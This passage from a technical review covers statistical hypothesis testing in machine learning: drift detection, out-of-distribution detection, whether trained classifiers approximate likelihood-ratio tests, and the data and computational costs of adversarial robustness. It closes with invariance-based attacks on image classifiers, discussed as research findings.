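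A simpler remedy is to keep the old score and reset its threshold by the order-statistic method, using 59 new null examples. This works because the method's proof holds for any score, as long as the held-out examples are independent of the score's training data and follow the current null distribution. Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive limit but not the power. After the shift in the running example, the new threshold would typically miss about 41% of class +1. It also goes out of date if the data keep drifting, because the method assumes that every example of a class comes from the same distribution.

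### Testing for drift without labels

Resetting the threshold requires knowing which new inputs belong to the null class, but labels often arrive late or never. Operators therefore commonly test whether the distribution of the inputs has changed. The null hypothesis, H0, is that a window of new inputs follows the same distribution as a reference set, much as in the batch tests for attacks.

For a single feature, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples. With K features, the operator can run K such tests and raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α. But these tests cannot detect a change that affects only how the features vary together. If two standard normal features go from independent to nearly identical, each feature's own distribution stays the same,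 so neither KS test can detect the change. The MMD statistic from the batch tests can, because it compares the features jointly.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first reduced each image to a few numbers, such as 32 principal components or the class probabilities from a trained classifier. They then simulated shifts in the data, for example by adding noise, altering images adversarially or removing images of one class. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and each test used between 10 and 10,000 new images. MMD scales badly with sample size, so they ran it on at most 1,000. A two-sample test on the outputs of a trained classifier performed best overall, with α at 5% and results averaged over five random splits.

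When only the class proportions change, the method works because the share of inputs that the classifier assigns to each class is a weighted average of fixed rates, with the class proportions as weights. If the matrix of those rates is invertible, different proportions always produce different predicted shares. In the running example, if class +1 grows from 50% to 60% of inputs, the cutoff at 0 assigns 58.7% of inputs to it, and about 260 inputs are enough to detect the change with 80% probability. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked well for other shifts, although a classifier's outputs can stay the same while its inputs change. They do not offer it as a defence against an adversary.

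*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, reproduces the detection accuracies of the earlier KS and MMD tests. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) runs the same statistical test in several software libraries, because implementation details may affect the test's speed and power. The study measures the share of shifted windows that cause an alarm, but an operator also needs to know how often unshifted windows cause one.

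### Significance is not harm

A drift test checks whether the distribution changed, but the operator usually wants to know whether the classifier got worse. Suppose both classes in the running example move 0.1 further from the cutoff at 0. The error falls from 6.7% to 5.5%. A test based on the average squared score detects this shift with 80% probability from about 930 inputs. With 10,000 inputs, it is practically certain to raise a highly significant alarm, even though the classifier has improved.

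Now suppose that the shift affects only 1% of the inputs, such as those from patients examined with a new scanner. In this subgroup, the scores of class -1 rise by 3, so the classifier gets 93% of that class wrong instead of 6.7%. The overall error rises only from 6.7% to 7.1%. A test of the average score over 1,000 inputs raises an alarm 5.8% of the time, hardly more than the 5% without a shift, and raising one 80% of the time would take about 113,000 inputs. If the operator tested the subgroup separately, ten of its inputs would be enough to raise an alarm almost 90% of the time.

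Choosing which subgroup to test is difficult, since testing many of them requires a stricter threshold for each. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a framework that searches for subgroups in which a model's performance has fallen sharply. It measures performance by the misclassification rate, which requires labels. Without labels, some harmful shifts cannot be detected. For example, if the two classes in the subgroup were equally common and exchanged their score distributions, the subgroup's overall score distribution would stay the same, but the classifier would misclassify 93% of the subgroup.

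Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, labelling the new inputs it ranks as most distinctive, and checking the original model on those. This requires few labels, but it measures accuracy on the most unusual new inputs rather than typical ones.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce the observed shift in old data with known labels and measure the model's performance on that data. This requires knowing what caused the shift. For example, more customers may have a recorded balance of zero because they have no money, or because a fault in the data pipeline is replacing missing values with zeros. The two causes can affect accuracy differently, and only the fault calls for a repair. In experiments with simulated faults, distinguishing between causes generally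 improved the estimates of both current performance and the benefit of a repair.

### Single inputs and the missing alternative

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input is foreign to the training data, for example a photograph of a dog sent to a classifier of skin lesions. H0 is that the input follows the training distribution P₀, but no distribution is stated for H1. The detector's false-positive rate can still be guaranteed, since that requires only clean examples, but its power cannot be guaranteed without a distribution for H1.

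Whether one detector is better than another always depends on which foreign inputs one assumes. Let A be the region that a detector flags, with P₀(A) = 5%. If foreign inputs follow P₀ restricted to everything outside A, the detector never flags any of them. A detector that flags 5% of inputs at random would catch 5% of them, so in the worst case it does better than any fixed region. No detector with a 5% false-positive rate can guarantee catching more than 5% of foreign inputs, because their distribution may be almost identical to P₀.

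Not knowing the alternative matters much less for large batches. If each observation takes one of K values, Wassily Hoeffding's test raises an alarm when the observed frequencies are too far from P₀ in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2022), in *Universal Neyman-Pearson Classification with a Known Hypothesis*, recount that its errors fall at the same exponential rate as those of a likelihood-ratio test that knows the alternative. However, its false-positive rate has an extra factor of order n^((K-2)/2) for n observations. They show how to remove this factor with a sufficiently large sample from the alternative. The factor is only √n for K = 3, but it is enormous for images because K is extremely large.

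With a single observation, Hoeffding's divergence reduces to -log P₀(x), so the test flags inputs with low probability under P₀. Many detectors do the same with a neural network trained to estimate the density of images. But the optimality result is about large batches and does not apply to one image.

Foreign inputs can have a higher density under the ordinary distribution than ordinary inputs do. Suppose ordinary inputs have 1,000 independent standard normal features, and foreign inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation. The ordinary density is highest at the mean, and the foreign inputs lie much closer to it, so a detector that looks for low density will almost never flag them. Yet the two groups are easy to separate, because the squared length of an input is around 1,000 for ordinary inputs and around 250 for foreign ones. Flagging inputs whose length is unusually small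 or large would catch these foreign inputs, but it would miss an input whose features all equal 1, since its squared length is 1,000.

The detector fails here even though the density is correct. With real images, errors in the estimated density may be the larger problem. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many density models fit the same training data, and that training selects one without accounting for how much their density estimates differ on out-of-distribution inputs.

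A very small error in a model can give foreign images a higher density than ordinary ones. Suppose the ordinary images are Gaussian with 784 pixels, and the model wrongly assigns one millionth of its probability to a foreign kind of image whose pixels vary 10% less. This lowers the average log-likelihood of the training images by only about 0.000001, which no developer would notice. But a foreign image then has a higher density than an ordinary one about 99% of the time, because the 10% difference compounds over all the pixels.

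One response is to supply an alternative hypothesis by training a second density model on images in general and using the ratio of the two densities as the score. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares such a likelihood ratio with the plain likelihood for a model trained on pictures of clothing. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

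| Foreign images | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.165 | 0.864 |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.998 | 0.546 |

The model gives a handwritten digit a higher likelihood than a piece of clothing in more than 80% of pairs, and the likelihood ratio largely corrects this. But on house numbers, the plain likelihood is almost perfect and the ratio is barely better than chance. The second model in the ratio is only a guess at H1. A developer who tested both scores only on handwritten digits would choose the ratio, which is the worse score for house numbers.

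## Does a trained network behave like a likelihood-ratio test?

A likelihood-ratio test needs only the ratio of two densities. Ordinary classifier training can produce this ratio without estimating either density, which would require describing every detail of an image.

### When the comparison is exact

A typical two-class network outputs a number f(x) between 0 and 1. Its developers train it to minimise the cross-entropy, which is -log f(x) for an example of class +1 and -log(1 - f(x)) for an example of class -1. Let s be the posterior probability of class +1 at x. The average loss there is

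-s log f(x) - (1 - s) log(1 - f(x)),

and its derivative with respect to f(x) is zero only when f(x) = s. If the network can be any function, it can reach this minimum at every x separately, so the best output is the posterior. Bayes' theorem then gives

L(x) = (π₀/π₁) × f(x)/(1 - f(x)).

The priors in this formula are the shares of the two classes in the training data, as *Neural Networks for Full Phase-space Reweighting and Parameter Tuning* (2019) points out. In the running example with equal shares, the best output is 1/(1 + e^(-3x)), which a single artificial neuron can represent. If only 10% of the training examples belong to class +1, the output crosses one half at x = 0.73 instead of x = 0, but the ranking of the scores and the ROC curve stay the same.

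The likelihood ratio applies only to the distributions in the training data. A network can therefore perform a perfect likelihood-ratio test on clean data and still not be the most robust classifier, as in the earlier example with two features of unequal strength.

### Limited networks, limited data

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed that a trained network that falls short of the exact posterior is still approximately calibrated as long as no smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss by much. Approximate calibration means, for example, that about 80% of the inputs with an output of 0.8 belong to class +1.

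Calibration is a much weaker property than optimality. Suppose a network outputs 93.3% for every positive score in the running example and 6.7% for every negative one. It is perfectly calibrated, and its decisions at a threshold of one half are optimal, but it cannot rank one positive score above another. At a false-positive rate of 1%, with ties broken at random, it therefore misses 86% of class +1, whereas the likelihood-ratio test misses 25%.

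Mislabelled training data also distort the ratio. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the best output f changes from s to 0.1 + 0.8s, so f/(1 - f) cannot exceed 9. The ranking of inputs stays the same, but no input would exceed a threshold of 12 on the supposed likelihood ratio. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) estimates the true posterior from noisy labels and uses it to set a threshold whose Type I error approaches the desired limit as the sample grows.

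Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman (2023), in *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers*, measured how accurately networks learn the likelihood ratio of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0.1 and -0.1. They trained 100 small networks on a million examples each. With cross-entropy loss, the average error in the estimated ratio was about 0.008, around a twentieth of the true ratio's typical difference from 1 (about 0.16). Another loss, which in theory also recovers the ratio, had an average error of 0.025 with a common output function and less than 0.008 with an exponential one. The theory therefore doesn't show which loss or architecture works best with finite data.

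### Inputs the training data do not cover

The loss is an average over the training distribution, so it does not constrain the network's output for inputs that have zero probability under that distribution. Suppose class -1 always has the score -1.5 and class +1 always has the score +1.5. One network predicts class +1 at every score above 0, and another predicts it at every score except exactly -1.5. Both can reach the lowest possible loss. The first still classifies correctly after any change to the score smaller than 1.5, while the second misclassifies class -1 after an arbitrarily small change.

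Outside the training data, the architecture largely determines the output. In Rizvi and colleagues' experiment, the networks trained with cross-entropy stayed within 3% of the true ratio even at scores beyond ±4, where there were almost no examples. They probably did so because such networks extend the log-likelihood ratio as a straight line, which is correct for two Gaussians of equal variance. With unequal variances, the true log ratio is a parabola, and the same networks would be inaccurate far from the data.

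### How near do small networks come?

*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026) compares trained networks with the Neyman-Pearson optimum. The main network had four hidden layers of 64, 32, 16 and 8 units and was trained for 50 passes through the data.

The first experiment used two Gaussian classes in four dimensions whose means are one standard deviation apart. During training, the network's two error rates stayed close to the optimal trade-off curve and approached the point where both equal 30.9%. This is an easy case, since a straight boundary is optimal. The experiment also tested the network at only one threshold after each training pass, not along its whole ROC curve.

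For other data, Aksoy and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the network's outputs for one class and for all other classes, which is at most the divergence between the inputs. They compared it with the negative logarithm of the miss rate, and treat a network as optimal if the two numbers are equal. The comparison comes from Stein's lemma, which states that for a fixed limit on Type I error, the lowest miss rate after n independent observations falls roughly like 2^(-nD), where D is the divergence in bits.

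| Data | Input divergence (bits) | Output divergence (bits) | -log₂ of the miss rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy 8 × 8 images of a white row or column | 26.6 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 0.6% |
| Yin-Yang (three regions of a disc) | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 16% |
| MNIST | 258.8 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 4% |

Stein's lemma applies to tests on many observations, but the network classifies one image at a time, so a miss rate in bits equal to the divergence doesn't show that the first network is optimal. For single decisions, the miss rate in bits can exceed the divergence, and an optimal test can fall below it. A coin toss has a divergence of zero and a miss rate of 50%, or one bit. In the running example, the optimal cutoff has a divergence of 6.5 bits and a miss rate of 3.9 bits, so it would count as inefficient by this standard.

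The row and column images allow a direct check because their likelihood ratio has a formula. Each pixel has a 10% chance of being flipped. If row i has aᵢ white pixels and column j has bⱼ, the likelihood ratio of "row" to "column" is the sum of 81^aᵢ over all rows divided by the sum of 81^bⱼ over all columns. The exact test has an error rate of about 0.1%, compared with 0.6% for the network.

Aksoy and colleagues conclude that well-trained classifiers keep all the evidence needed for the likelihood-ratio test. The Gaussian experiment is consistent with this, but the table is not, unless the divergence estimates for the outputs are much too low. Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis effectively discards the false-positive rate and call this a deliberate simplification. They did not attack any of the networks, so the results are not direct evidence about robustness.

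### More than two classes

With K classes, a network that minimises cross-entropy over all functions outputs K posterior probabilities, which determine the likelihood ratio for every pair of classes. But a classifier for the ten digits can make 90 kinds of mistake, instead of just one Type I and one Type II error, and a single ROC curve cannot show them all.

Aksoy and colleagues turn the problem into K tests of one class against the rest. "The rest" is a mixture of the other classes, so its distribution depends on their proportions. Suppose an image is equally likely under classes A and B and impossible under C. If B and C are equally common, the likelihood ratio of A to the rest is 2. If B makes up 90% of the rest, the ratio is about 1.1. A change in class proportions can therefore change the ranking of inputs in a one-against-rest test, though it doesn't affect a two-class ratio. Under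 attack, separate pairwise tests can also miss conflicts that involve three or more classes, as the triangle example showed.

### How much more data does a robust rule need?

A robust classifier may exist even if no one can learn it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. The optimal-transport bound addresses the first reason.

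In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied the second reason with two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. The class means are unknown, so the learner reverses the sign of the training examples from class -1, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with mean +1 or -1 depending on the class and noise of standard deviation 5. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. A defender who knew the means would make practically no errors, with or without an attack. The learner's approximate error rates are:

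| Training examples | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | practically 0 | 43% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.4% |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. On a clean input, the errors from this noise largely cancel out over 10,000 features. An attacker can make them all add up, so the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

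Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so that one example is still enough for a clean error of at most 1%. They proved that a robust error of at most 1% then requires on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Bhagoji and colleagues independently matched and extended this result.

The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm because the problem again becomes a test between two identical distributions. Suppose each class mean comes from a standard normal distribution. After a few examples, the learner's best estimate of each mean is still close to zero. If every estimate is smaller than ε, an attacker can subtract the estimate from the inputs of class +1 and add it to those of class -1, without knowing which classifier the learner chose. Given what the learner has seen, the two attacked classes then have the same distribution, so no rule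 can do better than 50%.

How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also considered features that are always +1 or -1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each feature back to ±1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is then enough. They suggest this helps explain why robust training works well on the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

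Bubeck and colleagues showed that if one of N candidate rules is robust, a learner can find one nearly as robust by choosing the candidate with the lowest error under attack on the sample. This requires a number of examples proportional to log N, or on the order of d for Schmidt and colleagues' problem. However, checking all the candidates may take exponential time.

### When the best test is too hard to compute

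The same paper gives a task where computation is the obstacle to learning a robust classifier. A simple linear rule classifies clean inputs, and a rule that withstands large changes to the inputs exists and can be identified from little data. But no efficient algorithm can learn a robust rule if it uses only averages over the data, as most training methods do, including gradient descent. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends this result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

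Their construction shows how an optimal test can exist but be too hard to compute to be useful. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Inputs in one class are a 0 followed by a generator's output, and inputs in the other are a 1 followed by truly random bits. Reading the first bit classifies clean inputs perfectly, but an attacker can set that bit to 0, and no efficient algorithm can then tell the classes apart.

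If the seed has 256 bits and the output has 512, the generator can produce at most one in 2²⁵⁶ of the possible strings. The total variation distance between the classes is therefore almost 1 even without the first bit, and the likelihood-ratio test almost never errs. Running this test may require trying 2²⁵⁶ seeds. A secret key makes the test fast, but a learner cannot find this key from examples.

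Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that even with the key, the known fast rule for this construction can correct only a fixed number of altered bits. They fixed this with error-correcting codes, which let an efficient rule tolerate changes to one eighth of the bits while remaining hard to learn. They also constructed tasks where robust rules exist but none is efficient.

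Their third result suggests that such tasks may be rare in practice. Any task with an efficient robust rule that is hard to learn would provide a basis for cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying natural images provided one, so they suggest that the right algorithm for such tasks may exist but not have been found yet. They caution that this result uses a strong definition of "hard to learn", in which one efficient attack must defeat every efficient learner. A natural task could still be hard to learn in a weaker sense.

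Later work has not settled the question. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes the computational side as less understood than the statistical side and examines which kinds of perturbation allow efficient robust learning. According to *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), many hardness results hold only under special conditions. Hardness can also protect the defender, since *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs classifiers whose adversarial examples are hard for an attacker with limited computing power to find.

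### Does a small change leave the true class alone?

The bounds and certificates for a perturbation budget are a reasonable standard only if no change within the budget alters the true class. In the running example, no change can alter it, because the class depends only on where the score came from. For images, the true class is usually what people see in the image, and a change within the budget may alter what they see.

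Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an invariance-based adversarial example as a change that alters an image's true class but not the classifier's answer. They looked for such changes to MNIST digits, using the nearest images of other classes as a guide, and asked 40 people to label the results. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

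With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the automated search succeeded for 21 of 100 digits. At 0.4 it succeeded for 37, and changes made by hand succeeded for 88% of 50 digits. Researchers had often trained and tested robust networks at these budgets.

One network had a proven robust accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, they matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the prediction stays the same even when it should change. The transport bound has the same defect on MNIST, where it is zero at a budget of 0.4. A classifier that reached this bound would give the original label to every altered digit, including those that people now read differently.

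Training against larger changes made networks more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks. When attacks with a budget of 0.3 changed the label people gave a digit, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained against attacks of that size never did. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but the pattern was similar for other defences and budgets.

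Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal the problem. In a simplified version of an example from Tramèr and colleagues, one feature is always +0.5 or -0.5, and its sign defines the true class. A second feature is +1 or -1 and nearly always agrees with the class in the dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate, and its answer stays the same when each feature changes by up to 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true class without changing the classifier's answer.

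A smaller budget does not fully solve this, because simple distances do not match human perception. By these measures, erasing a small object can change an image less than adding noise nobody would notice. Varying the training images by small rotations and shifts helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset with networks robust to such large changes, so the evidence for photographs is weaker.

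### "Type I" attacks

Tang and colleagues call an attack "Type I" if it changes the true class but not the classifier's answer, however much it alters the input. They call the usual small perturbations "Type II".

They argue that ordinary attacks work because the classifier uses irrelevant features, whereas "Type I" attacks work because it misses relevant ones. For example, they trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 0.8 or 1.0. The network had only 90 hidden units, so it ignored ten directions. Moving a point along those directions took it from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer, even though the network's ordinary error rate was below 0.01%.

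A larger experiment used photographs of faces, altered so that the person appeared to have a different gender while a face-recognition network still identified the same person. Thirty people judged the results, and the average success rate was 69.8%. Defences against small perturbations may not work against this kind of attack, called "Type I". At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean digits, one detector caught 73–90% of digits altered by four ordinary attacks but only 7.6% of those altered by the Type I attack.

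The names differ from the statistical terms because Tang and colleagues always treat the original class as the positive one. In statistics, H0 and H1 stay fixed whichever input the attacker starts from. For a spam filter, with "legitimate" as H0, the two uses compare as follows:

| What the attacker does | Statistical error | Tang and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords spam slightly so that it passes | Type II | Type II |
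| Alters a legitimate email slightly so that the filter blocks it | Type I | Type II |
| Turns spam into a legitimate email that the filter still blocks | Type I | Type I |
| Turns a legitimate email into spam that still passes | Type II | Type I |

Each attack's name indicates whether the attack changed the true class or the classifier's answer. An evaluator also needs to know the class of the original input to determine which error rate the attack raises.
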